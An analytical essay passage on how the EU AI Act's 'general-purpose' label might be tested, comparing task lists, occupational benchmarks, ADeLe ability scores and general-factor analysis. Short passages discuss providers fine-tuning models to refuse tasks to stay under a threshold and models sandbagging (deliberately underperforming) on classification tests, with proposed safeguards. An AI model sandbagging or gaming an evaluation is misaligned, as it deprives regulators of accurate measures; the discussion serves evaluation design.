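The same problem would arise for many other occupations. O*NET has 18,796 task statements for 1,016 occupations, an average of about 18.5 each, so a model that did most of one job would usually pass.

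A coarser list avoids this mistake but introduces others. O*NET's activity "Translate information for others" also includes decrypting seized data, a task for digital forensics analysts. A model that translated novels and broke codes would get credit for only one task. O*NET's groupings describe human jobs, and there is no reason they should match the similarities and differences that matter for a model.

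Regulators could require a model to do a share of the items on the list instead of a fixed number. Ten of the 332 intermediate activities is 3%, and 3% of the task statements is more than 560, which the translation model would never reach. But a model's share also depends on what else is on the list. O*NET includes a lot of physical work, and adding more construction or forestry tasks would lower every chatbot's share even if the chatbots stayed the same.

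Another possible definition treats two tasks as distinct if a model can be good at one and bad at the other. This works for the translation model, which cannot summarise a report. But a large language model may use much the same ability to translate and to summarise. The more general a model is, the fewer distinct tasks it might therefore appear to do.

### How well a model has to do each task

A good list would still not be enough, because a system can attempt a task without doing it well. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in theory write the rest of a complex report but would do so poorly. If the count included everything a system can attempt, autocomplete would pass most of the writing tasks on any list. Counting therefore needs a standard of performance, and the test becomes:

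count = number of tasks i for which sᵢ ≥ pᵢ

A model is general-purpose if its score sᵢ reaches the pass mark pᵢ on at least k of the listed tasks. Someone has to choose the list, k and every pass mark, and the Act's only guidance on the pass marks is the word "competently".

The pass mark can easily matter more than k. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on real work tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index. If a regulator set the pass mark at that standard, some of the most advanced models could have low counts.

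Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as models get larger. A model with 100 billion parameters may do things that a model of the same design with one billion cannot do at all, so its abilities are not limited to a fixed set of tasks. Classifying models by emergence still requires task lists and pass marks, because an evaluator can observe an emergent ability only by testing for it. To establish that the ability emerged with scale, the evaluator also needs smaller versions of the same model for comparison, and the provider may not have trained any. Uuk and colleagues accept that regulators cannot always identify such systems in advance, and that a system may be general-purpose even if nobody has observed emergence in it. The evidence in 2023 also came largely from language models, which made this approach less flexible than the others.

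Emergence is a reason to repeat a count of a model's tasks. Users sometimes discover abilities after a model's release, so a count at launch can be too low.

### Changing the count without changing the model

Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately keep a model below a threshold by making it do too few tasks or do them too badly. The provider of a specialised model that does 11 tasks could fine-tune it to refuse two. A chatbot's provider could hardly do the same, because the chatbot might pass hundreds of tasks and would have to stop passing nearly all of them.

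Moës's wording gives some protection against this because it covers what one can reasonably foresee a system doing, so a regulator could look beyond the provider's test results. The game AI Dungeon, which Uuk and colleagues discuss under adaptability, shows why a regulator might need to. Its makers customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. A count of the game's intended tasks would have come to about one, but users could reach the rest of GPT-3's abilities by typing the right prompts.

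Lobbying over the list of tasks is probably easier than altering a model. A company that sells translation software would want "translation" to be a single entry. Publishers who want to see a summary of the company's training data might prefer separate entries for legal, medical and literary translation. Both sides could make a reasonable case. Whoever maintained the list would be deciding the legal status of particular companies each time they merged or split an entry.

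The list would also need constant updating. O*NET's *Task Statements* page for release 26.1 lists 19,259 entries, 463 more than the release of May 2026. Another 328 new or revised statements in the current database are awaiting future data collection, and some of the database's links between tasks and activities date from March 2014. Changes on this scale would not affect a chatbot's classification, but removing or merging three entries could change the translation model's. Uuk and colleagues expected the work to need specialised staff, and suggested EU benchmarking authorities or experts on the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

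Tasks are hard to list because it is hard to decide what counts as one task. The European Commission objected to a list for a different reason in paragraph 14 of its guidelines, which was that models and their uses vary. This is a weaker objection, because variety only makes a list longer, and the US government already maintains a long list of tasks in O*NET. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* tries to avoid having to define a task by scoring cognitive abilities instead.

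### Occupational benchmarks as a ready-made list

Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have built benchmarks from real jobs, which come with a list of tasks and a way to mark them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work on which its tasks are based. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields in which its creators expect advanced AI to be most valuable.

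| Benchmark | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations, with 220 public tasks | Best models approaching the quality of experts' work (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2; about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | 12% for the best model at launch (November 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index figures, which come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), would make a poor measure of generality. Fable 5.2 completes more of the same demanding work than Opus 5.5, but it is not twice as general. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, although the models behind such agents were already clearly general-purpose. A legal test that required professional quality on a tenth of the projects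 would have excluded all of those models.

A single percentage also doesn't show breadth. A model could score 40% by doing 40% of the work in every field, or by doing all the work in a few fields and none elsewhere. To measure generality, an evaluator would have to count the occupations in which a model reaches a modest standard. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation on average, which gives little evidence for such a count. If an occupation counted when a model succeeded on at least three of its five tasks, a model with a 60% chance of success on each task would fall short in about a third of the occupations by chance.

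The count also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval with more reasoning effort, more context about the task and better scaffolding (the software around the model that helps it do a job). A provider that wanted a low count could run the test with little of each. Regulators would need to specify these settings or run the tests themselves.

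Even so, GDPval's list could help with the exceptions in the Commission's guidelines. A transcription model would probably do acceptable work in very few of the 44 occupations, while an ordinary chatbot would in many. That would support the Commission's view of both without anyone having to count the tasks involved in transcription. A code model would be harder to classify, since it might be useful to accountants and engineers as well as programmers.

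In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark from shares of GDP or O*NET's occupations. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in sectors where the strongest models earn back their cost, and they deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. In a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of GDPval by name. This choice of sectors makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it is a drawback for classifying models by generality, because the regulator also wants to know how well a model handles ordinary work in many sectors.

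On the other hand, GDPx covers cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), which are much closer to the dangers that worry regulators. A count that gave equal weight to every occupation on a broad list would treat such work as no more important than managing property. A model with exceptional skill in biology alone would score lower than a mediocre office assistant. A count of useful tasks would therefore be a poor way to decide which models to examine for systemic risk. It is acceptable for the basic general-purpose label, which does not have to track danger closely, and it may well fit that label's purpose better than training compute does.

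## Scoring a model on separate cognitive abilities

Intelligence tests measure a few abilities, such as reasoning and vocabulary, that many tasks require, because psychologists cannot list everything a person might have to do at school or work. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI models in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They propose scoring each model on four broad abilities and treating it as general-purpose if its scores are high enough overall. They also presented the proposal at a conference as *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*.

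Burden and three colleagues wrote their report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which released it as one of six studies by outside experts. The experts worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. The Commission drew on their findings for its guidelines but chose a compute criterion. Burden and colleagues wanted a test that follows Article 3(63) closely, is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, and stays relevant for about two years.

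### From 14 abilities to four

In this framework, an ability is something that some tasks require and others don't. A regulator that tests abilities doesn't have to decide whether translating from French and translating from Finnish are one task or two, since both mostly require understanding and expressing meaning in words. The regulator still has to decide which abilities to test and how finely to divide them. In a footnote, Burden and colleagues accept that counting specific problem types could give the same result if the regulator adjusted what counts as a "wide range" to match.

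One approach starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant model of human intelligence in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has three layers, with more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, ten broad ones in the middle and general intelligence at the top. Its critics say that it relies too heavily on factor analysis and neglects creativity, practical problem-solving and emotional intelligence. The theory describes people, so anyone who applies it to machines has to adapt it.

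Tolan and colleagues had already done so in 2021, when they drew up a list of 14 abilities to study how AI affects jobs. Burden and colleagues kept four of them:

- Attention and search: focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- Comprehension and compositional expression: extracting meaning from language and expressing ideas in it.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
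- Quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

Burden and colleagues dropped memory, planning, communication, navigation, vision, hearing, physical movement, emotional control, understanding other minds, and metacognition (judging what one knows), partly because fewer abilities mean less testing for developers. Leaving out movement is easy to justify, since a model can do much office work without a body. Leaving out planning is harder to justify now that many models work as agents on long, multi-step jobs. Burden and colleagues call the four abilities they kept the "most pertinent", but they offer no detailed argument against the other ten and concede that a different selection may be defensible.

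The framework also leaves out knowledge, which was never among the 14. A model that reasoned well but knew only tax law might do well on all four abilities if the test questions needed little outside knowledge, but most people would hesitate to call it general-purpose. The test that Burden and colleagues recommend includes scales for five fields of knowledge, but their framework doesn't use them, and this affects which models pass.

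### How ADeLe turns answers into scores

The recommended test is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The framework's four authors also co-wrote that paper, so they are recommending their own method.

An ordinary benchmark score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. ADeLe separates the two in four steps.

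1. Rate the questions. A language model (GPT-4o) reads each question and rates how much it demands of each ability, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. It follows a written rubric with three example questions per level. Zhou and colleagues applied 18 such scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Eleven scales cover abilities and five cover knowledge, while the last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

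2. Drop the questions that another demand dominates. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, the evaluator removes every question that demands more than level 3 of anything else. A model might fail a simple logic question in a pharmacology exam only because it doesn't know the drugs.

3. Plot the model's success rate against the demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points:

P(success at level x) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − a)))

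Here a is the model's ability and s is how steeply its success falls as questions get harder.

4. Read off a, the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. (Zhou and colleagues actually calculate the area under the curve, which usually comes to nearly the same number.)

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, based on the 3,785 questions that remained after the second step. It would answer about half of the questions at that level correctly, and more at level 3. A model that scores 4 would therefore answer only about half of level-4 questions correctly.

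The ability score doesn't depend much on the mix of questions. The same model answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. If an evaluator copied the hardest ones 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability score. Burden and colleagues therefore reject simple averages of benchmark results.

They would add a fifth step, norming the scale against people. Zhou and colleagues place a question at level l if a random group of 10^l people would have a 95% chance of including at least one who could answer it. At level 4, this is about one person in 3,300. Burden and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which makes it one in 10,000. Neither team has tested enough people to calibrate the levels. A few dozen answers per question would be enough at the lower levels, but confirming that only one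 person in 100,000 can answer a question would take about 100,000 people. For the hardest questions, Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier ones or recruiting experts. The choice of people would also matter, because a scientific question would look easier if the people tested were scientists rather than the general public.

They did not apply this step to the 15 models they classified, so those models' scores rest on GPT-4o's ratings alone. This leaves the meaning of "competently" open. They give a human-normed score of 50% as an example of a pass mark. If that means questions that half of all people can answer, it would fall below level 1, whereas the pass mark they discuss most favourably is 4.0.

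### Evidence for the ratings

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 900 items with ratings by five of the paper's own authors, who settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences such as law and medicine.

They then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple statistical program on the demand ratings and compared it with two alternatives that used the questions' text. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

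| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as the questions become less familiar. The last column matters most for generality, and a value of 0.75 means the predictions are useful but far from certain. The predictor used all the scales, including knowledge, so its success is stronger evidence for ADeLe as a whole than for a classification based on four abilities.

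The ratings also reveal weaknesses in existing benchmarks. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, which developed the method, compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks is meant to test with those it does test. The best benchmark scored 40% for validity, and nine scored zero. A regulator who assigned one benchmark to each ability could easily end up measuring something else.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026, and some descriptions of it have overstated its results. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on unfamiliar tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the share of predictions that were right. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe "routinely" reached an AUROC of 0.85 or higher, but in the original paper its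 predictions reached that level for only five of the 15 models, even on familiar tasks.

Other researchers have started to build on the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand ratings to study models' propensities, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important, because predictive models can show afterwards which ones are relevant to a set of tasks. That is a reasonable defence when the aim is prediction, but a legal classification has no later step for identifying the relevant abilities, so the abilities on the list directly determine the outcome.

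### The test on 15 models

Burden and colleagues took the ability scores of the same 15 models and combined them in three ways. For n scores a₁ to aₙ:

- Arithmetic mean: (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (a₁ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: n / (1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ)

The arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The geometric mean penalises weakness more, and the harmonic mean penalises it most.

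| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Passes at 3.5? | Passes at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | Yes | No |
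| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | No | No |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | No | No |
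| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | No | No |

The choice of average hardly matters for these models. Burden and colleagues tried every threshold from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and according to the figures in the table, changing the average doesn't change any model's category at any threshold. They therefore consider the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice, since it is the simplest.

This result may not hold for the models that are hardest to classify, because it comes from 15 language models with fairly even abilities. A specialised model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of about 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. It would meet a threshold of 4.0 only with the arithmetic mean.

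The threshold makes far more difference. Eight models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0, three at 4.25 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the decision to the authorities, but they write that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations of competence and captures the models that experts intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes at 4.0, but in their own table it fails, scoring 3.90 on the most lenient average.

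Llama 3.1 405B also fails at 4.0, while DeepSeek's distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold for systemic risk. A threshold of 4.0 would still release it from both sets of duties, because the systemic-risk label applies only to general-purpose models. (The chart of ability against compute in the framework report has an axis labelled only up to 10^22 FLOP, so the compute figures behind it seem to be far too low.)

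The missing knowledge scales probably explain part of this reversal. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, whereas training a model to reason step by step improves logic, mathematics and abstraction even in small distilled models. The framework includes the abilities that such training improves but omits those that size improves. On the full set of questions, many of which need specialist knowledge, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of the 14-billion-parameter model, with 71% correct compared with 70%, and Llama 3.1 405B answered 68% correctly.

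For less capable models, the framework conflicts with the Commission's guidelines. Llama 3.2 1B appears to be the Commission's Model H, since Meta reported the same 370,000 GPU-hours of training. It easily meets the compute criterion, but its ability score of 1.61 is below every threshold that Burden and colleagues seriously consider. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fails to meet even a threshold of 3.0, although people used it for a very wide variety of work.

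GPT-3.5's scores are low but very even, as its three nearly identical averages show. It was a general model, and the framework rejects it because its capability was modest. Some minimum ability is necessary because the Act requires competence. But a threshold of 4.0 mostly separates the strongest language models of early 2025 from slightly weaker ones that were just as broad.

Davinci-002 has 175 billion parameters, 175 times the number in recital 98, but scores only 0.90. Its developer had not fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues note that such models often repeat a question instead of answering it. The score reflects how the model responds to questions and is weak evidence of what it could do after some further training.

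### Passing each ability separately

Burden and colleagues also consider setting a pass mark for each ability instead of averaging the scores, and classifying a model as general-purpose if it passes on enough abilities. They give two passes as an example in one place and suggest three out of four in another. With a pass mark of 4.0, the model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would qualify under either rule, while a model with 3.9 on every ability would not pass on any. Requiring a pass on all four would exclude both models.

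The number of abilities is unclear. The framework has four domains, but the test produces six scores because it divides language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. Burden and colleagues varied the required number of passes from one to six. With six scores, language and reasoning each count twice as much as attention or abstraction, and the report doesn't explain why.

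Before any scoring, the framework excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would remove chess engines and weather models, and probably a transcription model that only turns sound into text. This rule may be one of the most useful parts of the proposal, because its reason for excluding these models relates to generality. It doesn't settle harder cases, such as a music generator that takes written instructions. Burden and colleagues would test each model in formats suited to it and count the format in which it does best. The first version of ADeLe contains only text questions, so someone would have to build a version for sound or images.

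### Ten abilities instead of four

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from the same theory of human intelligence and kept much more of it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities. An earlier version of the theory had 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities.

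The tasks, such as recalling a story or working out an unstated rule from feedback, are adapted from test batteries psychologists use on people. Evaluators can run the tasks by hand and replace them as better ones become available.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
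| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

As of August 2026, these were still the latest scores on the project's website, which had none for the much stronger models released since GPT-5.

A model's score can depend heavily on which abilities are counted. GPT-5 would score 90% instead of 57% if only reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted. These are the closest equivalents to three of the four domains in the European framework. GPT-5's weaknesses are mostly in memory, perception and speed, which Burden and colleagues leave out.

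The overall score also depends on which average is used. GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean across the ten abilities is zero, and its harmonic mean would be too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the arithmetic mean because exceptional performance in one ability can hide a complete lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar objection to equal weights and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent.

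This is a sensible doubt about AGI, but classification under the Act is a different question. A model that forgets every conversation can still translate, write programs and summarise reports for thousands of companies. GPT-4 scored only 27%, yet many businesses had already built products on it. Zhou and colleagues also question whether human categories such as working memory and processing speed reveal much about machines. The smaller selection of abilities probably fits the law's purpose better, although its omission of knowledge is hard to defend.

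*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychological theory fixed the list of ten abilities in advance, so nobody can pass by choosing the abilities that suit a particular system. Under the AI Act, a provider would instead prefer abilities that its model lacks, so a regulator who tests four abilities should also choose them before seeing anyone's scores. The paper also notes that the definition treats breadth as covering several domains and doesn't require a system to perform well under new conditions. The European framework shares this limitation because its scores come from existing benchmarks.

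### When a low score is an advantage

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score overstates its ability. All the questions in ADeLe come from public benchmarks, so newer models have probably seen some of them. An inflated score makes a developer look better on a leaderboard, but a provider may prefer a low score in a classification test, where contamination could push a fairly narrow model over the threshold and give its provider duties it shouldn't have. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to monitor for leaks and to update the questions or adjust the results statistically.

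A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The framework's safeguards against this include controlled test environments, restricted access to the questions, and fixed settings for every model. The evaluator would also paraphrase or reformat some questions to see whether the answers stay consistent. But in the same list, Burden and colleagues require the datasets to be public, which is hard to combine with restricted access. An official test would probably need private questions. ADeLe suits this well because evaluators can rate new questions with the public rubrics and place the results on the same scale.

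As with GDPval, the score depends on the settings. Zhou and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the other models 2,000. They also ran o1 at its low reasoning setting, so its score of 5.33 may understate what it could do. Access to a calculator or web search would raise some scores. Burden and colleagues require the same tools for every model but let policymakers decide which ones.

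These details matter most near the threshold. With the threshold at 4.0, GPT-4o misses by 0.10 and the 14-billion-parameter model passes by 0.13. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that providers might exploit such small differences, but they give no margins of error for the averages. Some of the samples are small, with fewer than 300 of the 16,108 questions left for verbal expression after filtering. Either model could plausibly have fallen on the other side of the threshold with a different set of questions. A regulator could treat scores within a few tenths of the threshold as undecided and look at other evidence.

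The test also takes more work than estimating compute. Running the full set of questions takes a few GPU-hours for a small model and can take hundreds or thousands for a large one. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same ability profiles.

### Keeping the scale up to date

ADeLe's scale has no upper limit, and a model's score doesn't depend on how other models perform. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of old ones, whereas it can when researchers extract a general factor from many models' results.

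The test is weaker at high levels of difficulty. In December 2024, Zhou and colleagues collected benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%, but they found very few good questions at level 5 or above. o1's score of 5.33 is already beyond most of the test and depends partly on assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. They propose a second rubric to divide the top level further, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version.

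This may not be a serious problem for deciding which models are general-purpose, because an evaluator only needs to know whether a model scores above 4.0, not whether it scores 7 or 9. Relying on GPT-4o to rate questions could be more troublesome. If its developer withdraws it, evaluators will need another model to rate new questions, and even a slightly stricter replacement could change how borderline models are classified.

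Small models will increase the pressure to raise the threshold. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 3.68, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and its 14-billion-parameter version already scored above 4.0 in early 2025. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically as models improve. If the Commission raised it each time, a model could lose the general-purpose label while other companies were still building on it. A fixed threshold would expand the category to include many models that run on an ordinary laptop, but it fits the Act better, because Article 3(63) doesn't compare a model with the most advanced ones.

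## Reducing many benchmarks to one general score

Burden and colleagues took their list of abilities from a theory about people. Researchers can also start from the results, by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and looking for patterns. The main pattern is that if one model beats another on one benchmark, it usually beats it on the rest. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern among people taking mental tests and attributed it to a single "general intelligence", now known as g. The equivalent in AI is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. Despite its name, this factor mostly measures how capable a model is rather than how general it is.

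### From a table of scores to a general factor

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, tests 33 language models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour to answer. MATH level 5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The table shows seven of the models.

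| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49.3% | 29.8% | 44.2% | 72.6% | −0.53 |
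| Ministral 8B | 43.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 72.6% | −1.47 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which has three steps.

1. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. The analyst subtracts each benchmark's average from the scores and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how much the models differ on that benchmark.
2. Find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation.) This sum is the first principal component, and it serves as the general score.
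3. Repeat the search for the variation that remains. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounts for less.

In these data, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for about 25%.

The first component's share is largely another way of expressing how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then:

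share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 70%. The formula doesn't include how varied the tasks are, and four arithmetic tests would probably produce a higher share than these four benchmarks did.

Factor analysis is a close relative that splits each score into two parts:

score of model j on benchmark i = λᵢ × gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The remainder, e, is specific to the benchmark and includes measurement error. Principal components mix shared and benchmark-specific variation, while factor analysis is meant to explain only the shared part. Researchers who use factor analysis often report proportions of this "common" variance, which are not directly comparable with proportions of the total variance.

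### A threshold set by a reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their score for the systemic-risk label, since the Act has no scale for comparing a model with the most advanced ones. They propose the first principal component, which they interpret as "general capabilities". With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it simplifies to:

score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro − 5.25

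For GPT-4o this gives 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

The regulator would then pick a model that is only just advanced enough to count and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example but thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach GPT-4o's score. Llama 3.1 405B does not, although it exceeds the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passes with a score of 1.11, although its training compute was only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on the 18 trillion tokens it reported for that series.

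The full proposal adds two benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering. Because these are expensive to run, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next stage requires 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass it take the remaining tests and receive an overall score.

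The stages identify some uneven models, but a model's strengths can still make up for its weaknesses in the overall score. A model that got every programming exercise wrong but scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on GPQA Diamond and 90% on MATH level 5 would still get about 1.5 on the four-benchmark version, well above GPT-4o.

The ranking is fairly robust to removing any one benchmark. The rank correlations from Hobbhahn and colleagues imply that each removal changed the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models. But the order of a single pair can decide a classification. Mistral Large scores just below GPT-4o, and without HumanEval it would score slightly higher than GPT-4o with the same weights.

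The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, ranked third from bottom because it often ran out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as solving 73.3% of the MATH level 5 problems, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, so the 69% and the exact weights deserve little trust.

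The weights may not matter much. On the standardised scores, each benchmark gets between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so a plain average would rank the models in nearly the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version like this and would recommend it to a regulator that wants the simplest reasonable method.

### What the general factor tracks

Larger studies confirm that one factor dominates. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took newer models from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

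| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance | Parameter count (correlation about 0.6) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance | Parameter count (R² = 0.47) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance | Release date (R² = 0.51) |

R² is the share of the factor's variation that size or date accounts for. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an R² of 0.36. All three studies therefore link the general factor to something much simpler than intelligence, though none of the links is close to perfect. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what the factor measures "achievement", because it resembles accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

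Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Statistically removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. Three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concludes that the single factor was illusory. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

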